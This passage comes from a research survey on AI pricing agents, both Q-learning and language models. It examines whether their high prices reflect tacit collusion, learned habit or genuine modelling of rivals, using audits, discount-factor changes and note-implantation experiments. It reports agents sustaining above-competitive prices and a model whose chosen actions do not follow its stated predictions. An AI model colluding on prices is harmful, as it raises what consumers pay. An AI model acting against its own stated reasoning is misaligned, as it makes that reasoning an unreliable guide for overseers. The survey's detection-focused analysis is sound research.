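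Courthoud's explanation of why the original agents missed this also applies to the standard market. Late in training, an agent occasionally tries a cut at random, but in the next period it almost always returns to the price its table selects. It has to explore twice in a row to discover that a second cut would be profitable. With five prices and the usual exploration schedule, the chance that it explores two particular prices in a row is about 1 in 75,000 after a million periods. The agent therefore keeps testing single cuts, which its own reaction makes unprofitable, and hardly ever tests a longer plan.

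Retraining gives a lower bound on the missed profit, because the new search may also fail to find the best plan. Courthoud proposes retraining as a way to detect collusion, but it would miss some cases. If the frozen partner plays grim trigger and firms are patient, no plan beats keeping the price high, so retraining would find nothing to exploit even though the threat of punishment kept the price high. The comparison with a partner fixed at the Nash price doesn't test for such a threat.

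Courthoud also tried a less demanding version that uses only one firm's past data. For each state and price, he took the latest recorded profit and next state, then calculated the best policy from these records. In the standard market, the new policy led to more competitive prices but did not earn significantly more, perhaps because it overfitted the records. A regulator using this version could mistake errors in the data for missed profit.

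### Checking every possible rule

With only two prices, researchers can find every pair of rules that are best responses to each other. A rule names a price for each of the four possible pairs of past prices, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules and 256 pairs of rules. Using the Nash and monopoly prices of the standard market, Den Boer and colleagues solved the Bellman equations and found that at most three pairs are equilibria. In these, both firms always charge Low, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift.

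They then ran 1,000 simulations with Q-learning agents. Both agents ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift in about 41 percent of the simulations, grim trigger in 2.4 percent and always Low in 3.6 percent. The other 53 percent ended in pairs of rules that were not equilibria. Yet both agents charged High about 75 percent of the time, so at least 30 percentage points of that must have come from pairs in which at least one agent was not playing a best response.

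The 53 percent figure is not directly comparable with the half of sessions that Calvano and colleagues placed outside equilibrium, because Den Boer and colleagues required a best response in every state, including states that never occur once play has settled. Calvano and colleagues almost never found an equilibrium with 15 prices by that stricter standard either.

The two-price calculation also shows that the best response changes as training proceeds. While the rival still picks many of its prices at random, always charging Low is the only equilibrium. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate falls below about 29 percent. An agent may therefore have learned a good reply to the rival it faced during most of its training and still miss profit against the frozen version.

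Enumerating every pair of rules quickly becomes impossible as the number of prices grows. Three prices give 387,420,489 pairs, and for 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. Checking one trained pair is still easy because it takes only one 225-state calculation for each agent.

### Small gains from brief cuts

Frick ran the impulse-response test on his neural-network agents after 50,000 periods of training and measured the undercutting agent's profit over 100 periods. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests, with a confidence interval from 30 to 43 percent. When it was profitable, the gain was at most about 1 percent with a δ of 0.95.

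Frick describes the unprofitable cases as mutual best responses, but the test doesn't establish that, because each test covers one agent and a mutual best response requires both agents in a pair to pass. Testing a single cut also reveals little about longer plans. Frick found that 83 percent of the unprofitable cuts stayed unprofitable when he repeated the same price for five periods. This is useful evidence, but the agent then went back to its old policy, and the repeated price was not necessarily the best one for a longer plan.

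The small gains are also weak evidence that the agent plans well. In Frick's own example, an agent earns 20 percent more for one period and its rival never responds. The agent's discounted profit rises by only 1 percent, because a single period is a small part of the total. The agent could earn far more by undercutting its rival for longer.

A price cut can be unprofitable even if the rival has not learned to punish it, because there is little to gain from undercutting a competitive price. At 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41 percent of the cuts were already unprofitable.

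Frick's agents also had a different goal from the one used to score them. They learned to maximize average profit over an unlimited future, where a one-period gain has no weight, so passing one up was not a mistake by that standard. A fair test of the whole plan would look for the repeating pattern of prices with the highest average profit against the frozen rival. Since these networks can charge any price in a range, the experimenter would have to approximate that pattern on a fine grid of prices or retrain one agent.

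### What missed profit says about the mechanism

An agent can earn all the available profit without modeling its rival. Two tit-for-tat agents in the High/Low market with δ at 0.9 each earn 100, which is the most either could earn against the other. An agent that always charges the Nash price against a rival that does the same also has a Q-loss of zero. Den Boer and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing collusion, that a small Q-loss shows at most that the agents are close to some equilibrium, not that punishment keeps prices high.

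An agent that models its rival can still miss a lot of profit. Suppose an agent knows that its rival plays tit-for-tat but looks only one period ahead. It charges Low every time and earns 15 once and 5 from then on, for a total of 60, which is 40 less than a tit-for-tat agent would have earned. An agent that plans perfectly also misses profit if it mistakes a rival that always charges High for one that plays grim trigger.

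A large gap is therefore evidence against the combined claim that the agent models its rival accurately, plans well with that model and pursues the profit the experimenter measured. The 17.5 percent average is good evidence against that claim for the audited Q-learning agents. A similar gap in another kind of agent, whose inner workings were unknown, would not rule out a poor model or a short planning horizon.

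If the agent can state forecasts, as a language model can, the experimenter can look for the reason it loses profit. The agent predicts the rival's reply in each relevant situation, and the experimenter solves the Bellman equation with these predictions in place of R(s). If the agent's prices match the resulting plan, its planning is sound and the lost profit comes from its forecasts. If not, either the agent plans badly or its stated forecasts do not guide its choices. This test requires a rival with a simple rule, such as a scripted one. When the rival is also a language model with 100 periods of history and changing notes, there are far too many states to solve the equation exactly.

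### Beliefs that settled play never tests

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that their trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and everything it sees in normal play agrees with those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong about situations that never come up. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including their replies to a price cut.

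Suppose two firms in the High/Low market both always charge High, and each believes the other plays grim trigger. With δ at 0.9, neither cuts its price, so each keeps seeing the High prices it expects. But either firm could earn 150 instead of 100 by undercutting forever, because its rival would keep charging High. Each firm models its rival and chooses correctly given its predictions, yet misses a third of the available profit.

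Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer the term as an interpretation, not a theorem. It fits Q-learning only loosely, because a Q-table holds no separate belief about the rival. The audit's conclusion that deviation "is never tried" also needs qualifying. The agents tried many single price cuts in training, and in 92 percent of pairs a single cut was unprofitable. But they hardly ever tried a profitable sequence of prices late in training.

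Almost any high price could be part of a self-confirming equilibrium. With δ at 0.95, two firms could both charge the same price, anywhere between the Nash and monopoly levels, if each believed that cutting its price would lead to the Nash price forever. So this concept can explain how high prices survive when undercutting would be profitable, but it can't distinguish an agent that keeps its price high out of habit from one that wrongly predicts its rival's response. Giving the agent evidence about the untested situations, such as a record of cuts that the rival ignored, could distinguish the two.

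## Changing how much the future counts

Another way to tell habit from prediction is to keep the rival the same and lower the agent's discount factor δ, which sets how much it values future profit. A threatened price war deters only a patient agent, so one that compares the threat with the immediate gain should start to undercut once δ is low enough.

Training new agents from scratch at several values of the discount factor δ shows which prices learning leads to at each value. Changing δ after an agent has finished training, then observing its next price, shows whether the agent weighs the future when it chooses a price. Nearly all the Q-learning evidence comes from training new agents. Such training can lead more patient agents to charge more even if they have no foresight.

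### Why a frozen Q-table ignores a new δ

In Q-learning, δ appears only in the update rule, which multiplies the best entry in the next row by δ and adds the result to the current profit. The agent chooses the price with the highest entry in its current row, so once learning is off, changing δ has no effect on its prices.

The agent that trained against tit-for-tat in the High/Low market with δ at 0.9 has a table whose row for "both charged High" holds 100 for High and 97.8 for Low. If δ drops to 0.3, a planner that knows the rival's rule calculates that undercutting is worth about 17.1 and holding the price only 14.3, so it undercuts at once. The trained agent still charges High because its table still holds 100 and 97.8. These entries can't be converted to the new δ, because each is a total that already includes the old weights.

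An agent could respond to a new δ if it stored the profits separately by date: 10, 10, 10 and so on after High, and 15, 2, 10, 10 and so on after Low. It could then apply any δ to the two lists, but it might keep using the same lists after a new rival arrived. The successor representation can adjust to new profits but would fail to respond to a new δ, because in its usual form it stores future situations already weighted by the old one.

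A designer could also make δ one of the table's inputs and train the agent at many values of δ. The frozen agent would then change its price with δ, but only because it had learned a separate habit for each value.

Switching learning off is especially important here, because a learning agent can react to a lower δ within a few periods and look like a planner. Suppose δ falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, which is not enough to make undercutting tit-for-tat profitable. The agent charges High, earns 10 and updates the entry for High from 100 to

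0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.8 × 100) = 98.5

After another period at High, the entry for High falls to about 97.0. The entry for Low is still 97.8 because the agent hasn't used it, so the agent undercuts in the third period. A planner would have stayed at High, which is the best response to tit-for-tat whenever δ is above 0.625. The lower δ has made every old entry too high, and the entry in use falls first, so the agent tries its other price. In effect, lowering δ has given the agent optimistic starting values.

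### What retraining shows

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues compared agents that explore randomly with agents that begin with optimistic starting values. They trained both kinds at a range of discount factors (δ), with 1,000 simulations for each setting. Because the products were identical, even a permanent price war could deter undercutting only if δ was about 0.5 or higher. When δ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is the competitive price.

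The random explorers followed this pattern, pricing competitively at low δ and charging more as δ rose. At high δ, they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and forced price cuts set off punishments. But the agents with optimistic starting values charged high prices even when δ was close to zero, where fear of a price war cannot be the reason.

Calvano and colleagues draw their explanation from work by Banchio and Mantegazza on agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent updates only its value estimate for the action it has just taken, and the estimate for defecting adjusts faster than the estimate for cooperating. The two estimates can then stay nearly equal as they change, while the agent switches back and forth between the actions. More random exploration prevents this, and the agents learn to defect.

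The random explorers' results do not require foresight. When δ is zero, each table entry moves towards the current period's profit alone, so undercutting ends up with the higher entry. When δ is high, the low profits that tend to follow a price cut lower its entry. The experimenter's choice of δ shapes the table, but the agent then chooses prices from it without using δ.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) varied both the discount factor δ and the reward for cooperation, R. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 25 if both defect and R if both cooperate, where R was 32, 40 or 48. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents for each combination of R and δ, then froze the policies and recorded 1,000 more rounds. All starting values were lower than the worst possible payoff stream,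 so optimistic starting values played no role.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, with human players' percentages in brackets. The human data come from laboratory experiments in which δ was the chance that the game would continue for another round. Each column heading also gives (50 − R)/25, the δ above which grim trigger deters defection.

| δ | R = 32 (threshold 0.72) | R = 40 (threshold 0.40) | R = 48 (threshold 0.08) |
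|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (8) | 0 (21) | 3 (45) |
| 0.75 | 0 (19) | 0 (60) | 31 (68) |
| 0.90 | 9 (36) | 39 (80) | 66 (89) |
| 0.95 | 38 (52) | 55 (83) | 60 (88) |

Cooperation among the agents generally rose with both δ and R, but it started only at values well above the theoretical thresholds. With R at 40, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 0.40, yet the agents almost never cooperated at a δ of 0.75. This was not necessarily a mistake, since defecting is the best reply to a rival that always defects.

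The effect of δ also depended on how much the agents had explored. In the main runs, random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times, and cooperation at R = 40 was 39 percent with δ at 0.90 and 55 percent with δ at 0.95. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the number of updates to 1,000, cooperation was about 20 percent at the lower δ and about 85 percent at the higher one. A planner that knew its rival's rule would switch at the same δ however much it had explored.

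The drop from 66 to 60 percent in the last column is even harder to reconcile with planning. It comes from a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, under which an agent cooperates only after both players have defected. The share of agents using it rose from 56 to 64 percent as δ went from 0.90 to 0.95. Two such agents alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Either could earn 50 instead of 48 by defecting in the cooperative round, and it would lose nothing later because its rival will defect in the next round anyway. These agents therefore missed extra profit that was available at any δ.

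### Language models told to be impatient

A language model can read δ in its prompt, so an experimenter can change it without retraining anything. The published results conflict.

In their main experiment, Keppo and colleagues listed δ as a number beside the unit cost in the prompt and told the agent to maximize its discounted profit. Fish and colleagues instead used words. In P3, a version of their prompt P2 that no longer made long-run profit the top priority, they asked the agent to maximize profit over many periods while recognizing that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit.

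| Model | What the prompt said about the future | Runs | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | δ = 0.95 | 10 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | δ = 0 | 10 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4 | Maximize long-run profit (P2) | 21 | 1.689 |
| GPT-4 | Earlier profit is preferable (P3) | 12 | 1.685 |

The DeepSeek agents told that δ was 0.95 settled 22 percent above the competitive price, and those told that it was 0 settled almost exactly at that price. Instructing GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit hardly changed prices or profits.

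The instruction did change the GPT-4 agents' written plans, which were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as under P2. Nearly all the sentences about price wars were about avoiding one, although a planner that cares less about the future should worry less about them. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model think about it more, much as people struggle to suppress a thought. Since notes about avoiding price wars raised prices slightly when the researchers implanted them, the extra concern may have offset the effect of some real impatience on prices.

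The two results may conflict less than they seem. The P3 instruction to prefer earlier profit is consistent with any δ below 1. In this market, the threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting once δ reaches roughly 0.4, so a planner could follow P3, assume a δ of 0.95 and correctly keep its price unchanged. P3 also specified profit "over many periods", which encourages giving later profit more weight. Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, stated δ as a number and varied it across almost its whole range.

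The choice of model also matters. When Garra ran P2 on DeepSeek-V3.1, the average price was below the Nash price of 1.47, and only 29 percent of runs ended above it. The same wording produced an average price more than 20 cents higher with GPT-4. Sample size is less likely to explain the conflict. Twelve runs could easily miss an effect of a few cents, but probably not one as large as the 33-cent difference between the patient and impatient DeepSeek-R1 pairs.

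In a 2023 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues found that δ also had no effect on the cooperation rate of an older model, GPT-3.5. The reward for cooperating had no effect either. An agent that ignores rewards has a more basic problem than failing to discount them. Fish and colleagues' 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2 used only P1, so it did not test discounting.

### Calculation or association?

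The DeepSeek-R1 prices look like those of an agent that uses δ correctly, but the model may only have learned from its training text that impatient sellers charge low prices. One agent wrote that a discount factor of 0.95 "stresses future gains", which treats the number as a label for patience. Keppo and colleagues quote no reasoning in which an agent multiplies a future profit by δ, and they state that their experiments do not identify how the agents arrive at their prices.

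At δ = 0, the agents' prices closely matched the competitive price of 1.47. This is some evidence against a crude association, which would not predictably lead to that particular price. But agents with only a general push to compete could also have found it by trial and error, because they saw up to 100 periods of their own profits.

Keppo and colleagues also paired an agent told that δ was 0.95 with one told that it was 0, and the average price was 1.62. In the run they describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65, well below the 1.80 typical of two patient agents. Its own δ was still 0.95 and it had no information about its rival's δ, so an association between patience and high prices cannot explain the lower price. The agent must have reacted to its rival's prices, either by predicting them or by following them down.

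The impatient agent in that run charged about 1.60, again five cents below its rival's price of 1.65. The best one-period reply to that price is about 1.55, but charging 1.60 cost the agent only about 1 percent of its profit.

The results for GPT-5-mini point much more strongly to an association. Keppo and colleagues ran five markets, each with two impatient agents, and prices settled at an average of 1.046, just above the cost of 1. By the demand formula, each firm earns about 0.023 per period at that price. An agent that raised its price to 1.33 while its rival kept its price unchanged would have earned about 0.079 in the same period. An agent that cared only about current profit would therefore have had a reason to raise its price.

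Patient GPT-5-mini agents erred in the other direction, settling at 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At 2.31 each firm earns only about 0.239, compared with 0.337 at the monopoly price. When Keppo and colleagues told patient agents to avoid collusion, they charged 1.044, almost the same as impatient agents. The instructions to be impatient and to avoid collusion are quite different, but they may have triggered the same general tendency to compete hard.

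All of these experiments kept δ fixed from the first period, so each agent's price history had built up under its own δ. A sharper test would let two agents settle with δ at 0.95, then copy the market and change δ in one agent's prompt in only one of the two copies. It would then compare that agent's next price across the copies.

A rival with a fixed price makes a good control. If the agent has the demand formula and knows that its rival will always charge 1.80, its best price is about 1.61 at every δ. An agent that lowers its price below this when δ falls is reacting to the idea of impatience.

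### Two punishers, two discount factors

To tell whether the agent is calculating or has only learned to link "impatient" with "cheap", an experimenter needs two rivals for which the same fall in δ should lower the agent's price against one but not the other. The permanent punisher and the two-period punisher are such a pair in the High/Low market. After the agent cuts its price, the permanent punisher charges Low forever. The two-period punisher charges Low for exactly two periods, whatever the agent does during them, and then returns to High.

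While the two-period punisher charges Low, the agent's best reply is also Low, which earns 5 instead of 2. An agent that cuts therefore earns 15, 5 and 5 before the rival returns to High, and an agent that holds its price earns 10 in each of those periods. Holding is at least as good if

10 + 10δ + 10δ² ≥ 15 + 5δ + 5δ²

This simplifies to δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The permanent punisher deters cuts from a δ of 0.5. Between these thresholds, a planner should undercut the two-period punisher and leave the permanent one alone. Lowering δ from 0.70 to 0.55 brings a planner into this range:

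| Rival | δ | Value of staying at High | Value of the best plan that starts with a cut | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-period punisher | 0.70 | 33.3 | 32.4 | High |
| Two-period punisher | 0.55 | 22.2 | 23.1 | Low |
| Permanent punisher | 0.70 | 33.3 | 26.7 | High |
| Permanent punisher | 0.55 | 22.2 | 21.1 | High |

The agent needs an accurate description of its rival, because the two punishers' records look the same until one of the sellers cuts its price. The experimenter should reset the market before each trial, since the permanent punisher responds to a single price cut by punishing in every later period.

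If the agent only links impatience with low prices, changing δ should have the same effect against both rivals. However, an agent with slightly richer associations could match all four of the planner's choices without calculating anything. It might lean towards Low when δ sounds small or when the punishment sounds mild, but charge Low only when both apply.

Testing more values of δ would help expose such an agent. A planner should undercut both rivals when δ is 0.45, only the two-period punisher at 0.60, and neither at 0.65. An agent with only a rough sense of "small" and "mild" would be unlikely to switch at just these points.

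Changing the profits is an even better check because it moves the thresholds without changing the wording about patience. If each firm earns 7 instead of 5 when both charge Low, a price war is less costly, and the threshold rises to 5/8 (0.625) for the permanent punisher and to about 0.884 for the two-period punisher. With δ held at 0.70, a planner that previously stayed at High against both rivals should now undercut the two-period punisher, because undercutting is worth 35.5 and staying at High is worth 33.3. It should still stay at High against the permanent punisher, where undercutting is worth only 31.3.

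The experimenter can also describe δ without mentioning patience. As Kasberger and colleagues point out, a discount factor is equivalent to a chance that the game continues if the player is risk-neutral. The experimenter could therefore tell the agent that the market has a 45 percent chance of closing after each period, instead of stating that δ is 0.55. Another version could call the agent "patient" when δ is 0.55 and "impatient" when it is 0.70, and a planner should respond to the value of δ rather than the label.

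Some of the differences in value are only 3 to 5 percent, so an agent that calculates roughly could choose the wrong price. The experimenter should first confirm that the agent can work out the totals when asked directly. If it can but still chooses the less valuable price, the problem lies in acting on its forecast rather than in arithmetic. Language models also vary from one call to the next, so each combination needs many repetitions.

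If the agent's notes include a plan to hold the price, written when δ was 0.70, the agent could follow it for consistency after δ had changed, even if a new calculation might favor a different price. Giving the agent identical notes at both values of δ, with no recommended price, would prevent this.

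## Altering what the agent remembers or is told

An agent's memory is an input, like δ, so an experimenter can edit it without changing the market or the rival. The edit can change the record of past prices, the agent's notes to itself, or what the experimenter tells the agent about its rival. The table shows what each explanation predicts and which control each edit needs.

| Edit | Conditioned retaliation | Opponent modelling | Control |
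|---|---|---|---|
| Price record: add a recent cut by the rival | Price falls if the cut matches the trigger | Price changes only if the cut changes the forecast | Make sales and profits fit the false price |
| Price record: change how the rival reacted to older cuts | No change | Price moves as the new forecast implies | Keep average prices and the latest prices the same |
| Notes: change what they report about the rival | No change | Price moves as the new forecast implies | Insert a neutral note and treat the other files identically |
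| Supplied belief: state the rival's rule | No change | Agent charges the best price against that rule | State a wrong rule in the same format |

### Q-learning agents without memory

A Q-learning agent's only record of recent play is the row it looks up in its table. Suppose two frozen agents normally charge 1.78, and an experimenter makes one of them look up the row for "both charged 1.78" in every period. That agent keeps charging 1.78, even when its rival cuts its price. Any frozen table would give a constant price if the same row were always looked up, so the result doesn't explain why the agent learned to charge 1.78.

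To test whether retaliation keeps prices high, the experimenter has to train new agents without memory. Each agent's table shrinks from 225 rows to one, so neither agent can make its price depend on what the other did. A price cut then can't trigger retaliation, and the competitive price is the only equilibrium. Prices should fall if retaliation had been holding them up, but stay high if the agents had simply missed the chance to undercut. Because prices should fall whether the retaliation was a habit or part of a plan, the test can show whether retaliation matters but not whether it is based on a forecast.

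The experimenter also needs to vary how the agents explore, because Calvano and colleagues found in 2023 that table entries that start too high can keep prices up even without memory. When they combined such entries with random exploration, prices moved closer to cost as the share of random exploration grew. Lambin found that memoryless agents also charge high prices in the original market, which is another reason to run this control.

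An agent that remembers only last period's prices can still punish for more than one period. The hand-built grim table that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested could punish forever, because its own last price indicated that a punishment was under way.

### Punishment by agents that cannot see their rival

Hiding the rival's price from an agent might seem to prevent it from punishing the rival. Courthoud discusses the economist Joseph Harrington's suggestion that, in a market this simple, the law could prohibit any algorithm that bases its price on a rival's past prices. Harrington said he was not recommending the rule for real markets.

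Courthoud's agents would have passed Harrington's test, because each could see only its own last price. But after one agent was forced to cut its price, it lowered the price further while its rival did not react, a pattern Courthoud calls self-punishment.

A third price in the High/Low market shows how this can work. Suppose that while the rival charges High, the agent earns 10 from High, 15 from Low and only 3 from a new price, Floor. The agent has learned to charge High after High, Floor after Low, and High after Floor. With δ at 0.9, a single cut is worth

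15 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 100 = 98.7

This is less than the 100 from staying at High, so the cut looks like a mistake, even though the rival never reacts and charging Low in every period would be worth 150.

The mistake can survive because Q-learning updates only the entry for the price the agent charges. In the row for "I last charged Low", the entry for Floor is 3 + 0.9 × 100 = 93. High would be worth 100 in that row, but its entry might still be 90 from early training, when the rival often charged Low. Late in training, the agent reaches this row only after an occasional random cut. It then almost always charges Floor, which leaves the entry for Floor at 93 and the entry for High at 90.

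Self-punishment is a clear example of a learned reaction that involves no forecast. The agent is not responding to a rival's price cut, and it cannot be trying to influence a rival that doesn't see its price. Self-punishment also weakens the 2020 study's inference that an agent must be anticipating punishment if it does not return straight to its old price after a forced cut. Courthoud's agents don't return straight away either, although no punishment is coming.

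An agent that can't see its rival's price may still be able to work it out from its own sales. If e₁ stands for exp((a − p₁)/μ), rearranging the demand formula of the standard market gives the rival's price as

p₂ = a − μ ln(e₁/q₁ − e₁ − 1)

When both firms charge 1.925, each sells to 36.5 percent of customers. If the agent's share falls to 21.6 percent, the formula gives a rival price of 1.66. An agent without the formula could still retaliate whenever its sales drop. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a classic model by Green and Porter in which firms cannot observe each other perfectly, and a price war can start even though no firm has cut its price. To hide the rival properly, an experimenter therefore has to hide sales and profits as well as prices. The uninformed agent in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues could see its own sales, so the rival was only partly hidden from it.

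Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own last price, in markets with unit costs ranging from 1 to 1.7. The agents learned to earn high profits mainly in the higher-cost markets. When the researchers stopped the agents' learning and gave them new partners, profits stayed virtually the same as in training, whereas they had collapsed for agents that could see both prices. The researchers explain that an agent with less information must rely on simpler patterns, which are less specific to one partner.

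But much of this robustness follows from the agents' design. A frozen agent that sees only its own last price will produce the same sequence of prices from a given starting price, whoever its partner is. If it settles at the same price from every starting price, a new partner cannot change where it ends up. The researchers restarted the original pairs from random prices and found that they generally had a single stable outcome. An agent that always charged High would do equally well on the rematching test, so high prices after rematching are not evidence that the agents can cooperate with new partners.

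When learning resumed, profits fell below those of the frozen agents, whereas further learning had restored collusion among agents that saw both prices. Profits may have fallen because the agents were starting to discover profitable price cuts, but the experiment did not test this.

### Erasing a language model's notes

A language-model agent has more memory to edit, and its notes are separate from its price history, so an experimenter can erase either one without changing the other. Fish and colleagues store their agents' plans and insights in two files, whereas Bichler and colleagues combine them in one field.

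In their runs with a single GPT-4 seller, Fish and colleagues also erased each file on its own. They ran each version 12 times and counted how often the price settled within 5 percent of the most profitable one:

| Files erased after every period | Runs that reached the best price |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 |
| Plans | 11 of 12 |
| Insights | 12 of 12 |
| Both | 6 of 12 |

In every version, the model still had to write both files before setting its price. Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning, so skipping the files might have hurt performance even if the agent never used them again. The results suggest that either file can largely replace the other. But these runs had no rival, so they do not show whether the notes contain anything like a model of one.

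The same erasure in a two-firm market would be informative just after a forced price cut. A retaliation habit based on the latest prices should survive, because those prices are still in the prompt. A forecaster that had stored its estimate of the rival in its notes would have to rebuild it from the price history. If the last 100 periods included several earlier cuts and the rival's reactions to them, a good forecaster could do this, and its price might not change. The test works better if the only useful evidence about the rival is more than 100 periods old, so that it survives only in the notes.

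### Implanting a new plan

To test whether the content of the notes affects prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They return a finished run to an earlier point, replace the agent's notes and let it choose a price again. The price history is unchanged, so they can compare the new price with the one the agent originally set in that period.

The researchers first searched the GPT-4 agents' plans from their main experiment for mentions of price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, 239 mentioned a price war or pricing war. A separate language model turned each of these 239 sentences into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers compared these lists with those for reference sentences about avoiding or starting a price war, and 221 of the 239 were closer to the sentences about avoiding one.

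The researchers chose three of the sentences closest to the idea of avoiding a price war from the plans of agents with the P1 prompt. Two advise against drastic price drops and one against constantly undercutting the competitor, because a price war could reduce profits.

The researchers implanted each of the three sentences in both agents in all 42 sessions, at every period from 2 to 13, for a total of 3 × 42 × 2 × 12 = 3,024 observations. Each time, the sentence replaced the agent's plans, and the researchers erased the insights file in case it contradicted the new plan. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Fish and colleagues describe this as about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, although it is closer to 4 percent of the 0.92 markup.

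They then repeated the procedure with four sentences that recommended undercutting the competitor or testing price cuts. This gave 4,032 observations, and prices fell by 0.038.

Erasing the insights file creates a problem for interpreting either result alone, because losing the old notes could itself have changed the price. Suppose this loss has an effect e, the price-war sentences have an effect w and the undercutting sentences have an effect u. If the effects simply add up, the two experiments give

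e + w = 0.039

e + u = −0.038

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w − u = 0.077, whatever the value of e. Losing the old notes cannot explain why prices rose in one experiment and fell in the other, so the specific recommendations in the sentences must have affected prices.

The calculation cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of sentence. If losing the old notes raised prices by 0.039, the price-war sentences had no effect and the undercutting sentences caused the entire difference. Implanting a neutral sentence, such as a reminder to record the price each period, would have directly measured e, the effect of losing the old notes. The erasure experiment with a single seller gives little reason to think e is small, because an implanted agent loses its old plans as well as its insights, and losing both hurt performance most.

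Separate results for P1 and for P2, the prompt that encourages riskier experiments, suggest that losing the old notes may have had some effect.

| Implanted sentences | P1 | P2 | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The difference between the two kinds of sentence is similar under both prompts, but all the P1 figures are lower. If the two kinds push prices equally hard in opposite directions, the original notes had been keeping prices about 0.015 higher under P1, and about 0.017 lower under P2, than they were without them. The data also fit Fish and colleagues' explanation, which is that P1 agents already tend to avoid price wars even when they don't write about them, so another reminder adds little.

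The implantation experiment shows that notes affect prices, which reading the notes alone could not establish, but it doesn't show that the agents inferred what they wrote in their notes from their rivals' behavior. The implanted sentences came from other sessions, so they could not have been conclusions about the rival the agent was facing. In period 2, the agent had seen only one price from that rival. GPT-4 could also have learned from its general training that sellers should fear price wars.

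The agents' reactions to each other don't settle the question either. Fish and colleagues measured how an agent's price in periods 101 to 300 varied with its rival's previous price. A rival price 10 cents lower was associated with a price about 1 cent lower under P1 and 0.2 cents lower under P2. P1 agents also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. A forecast of retaliation could explain both findings, but so could a prompt that separately encourages cautious notes and closer price matching.

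A stricter test would implant a fact about the rival instead of advice on what to charge. In the High/Low market, the experimenter could write in one version of the notes that the rival copies every price cut in the next period, and in the other that it ignores cuts. With δ at 0.9, a planner should charge High after reading the first version and Low after reading the second. To check that the agent isn't just associating retaliation with high prices, the experimenter could announce that the market will close after the current period. A planner should then charge Low with either version, because the rival will have no chance to retaliate.

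Swapping notes between agents could help show where the notes' content comes from. One agent would play against a rival that retaliates and another against a rival that doesn't, and each would write notes. The experimenter would then give each set of notes to a different fresh copy of the agent, with identical price histories. A price difference in the expected direction would mean that the original agents had recorded something useful about their rivals. The experimenter should still check whether the notes describe the rival or only recommend a price, since an agent could find a good price by trial and error.

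### Telling the agent what its opponent believes

To model an opponent successfully, an agent must infer how the opponent will act and use that estimate to choose its own action. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested these two abilities separately in a repeated game of hide-and-seek.

In each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. In the main tests, the language model played against programs that update their beliefs by known rules. The simplest program learns how often the other player picks each option. More advanced versions assume the other player is also learning and try to model that learning. The researchers could therefore calculate exactly what a program believed about the language model's next choice and how likely the program was to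 pick each option itself.

In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the record of a match, along with either its own estimate of what the opponent believed or the opponent's true belief. It then predicted the opponent's next choice and made its own. The test covered 54 decisions from six recorded matches. With the true belief, its typical forecast error fell from about 21 percentage points to 12, and it chose the best action 52 times out of 54, compared with 36 times when it used its own estimate.

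A third version gave the model a belief taken from a different match, because any extra number in the prompt might change the model's choices. The model's expected loss from choosing the wrong action was 0.30 points per decision lower with the true belief than with the unrelated one, so the improvement depended on the belief being correct.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer the opponent's belief itself. In another 24 matches, it saw only the history of play. When the researchers asked it to state the opponent's belief before predicting the opponent's choice, its typical forecast error was about 24 percentage points, compared with 25 when they did not ask. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model's estimates of the opponent's belief were off by about 16 points, whereas answering 50 percent every time would have been off by only 11. In a smaller pilot, the researchers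 gave the model its own earlier answers as a form of memory, with mixed results.

The history contained useful evidence, since a predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained for this game had a typical error of about 14 points when given the same history. GPT-5.4 could also do the necessary calculations. When the researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules and let it carry forward its own calculations, its predicted probability was within 0.1 percentage points of the correct one in 52 of 54 cases. It apparently struggled to infer the opponent's rules and current beliefs from the history.

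Even using the true belief did not require much strategic reasoning. If the hider expects the seeker to pick the first option, it will tend to pick the second, so the seeker should pick the second too. GPT-5.4 could have applied this rule without thinking further ahead. Its choices also had no effect on later rounds, because the matches were recordings. Pricing is harder because the agent has to predict how the rival will react to the price the agent sets.

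A model can also state a prediction and then choose an action that doesn't follow from it. Xie and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, state a prediction, the best action and its final action. In 1,000 decisions as seeker, its final action always matched the one it had called best, but that action was the right response to its own prediction only 394 times. An experimenter who finds a sensible forecast in a pricing agent's notes therefore still has to check that the agent's price follows from it.

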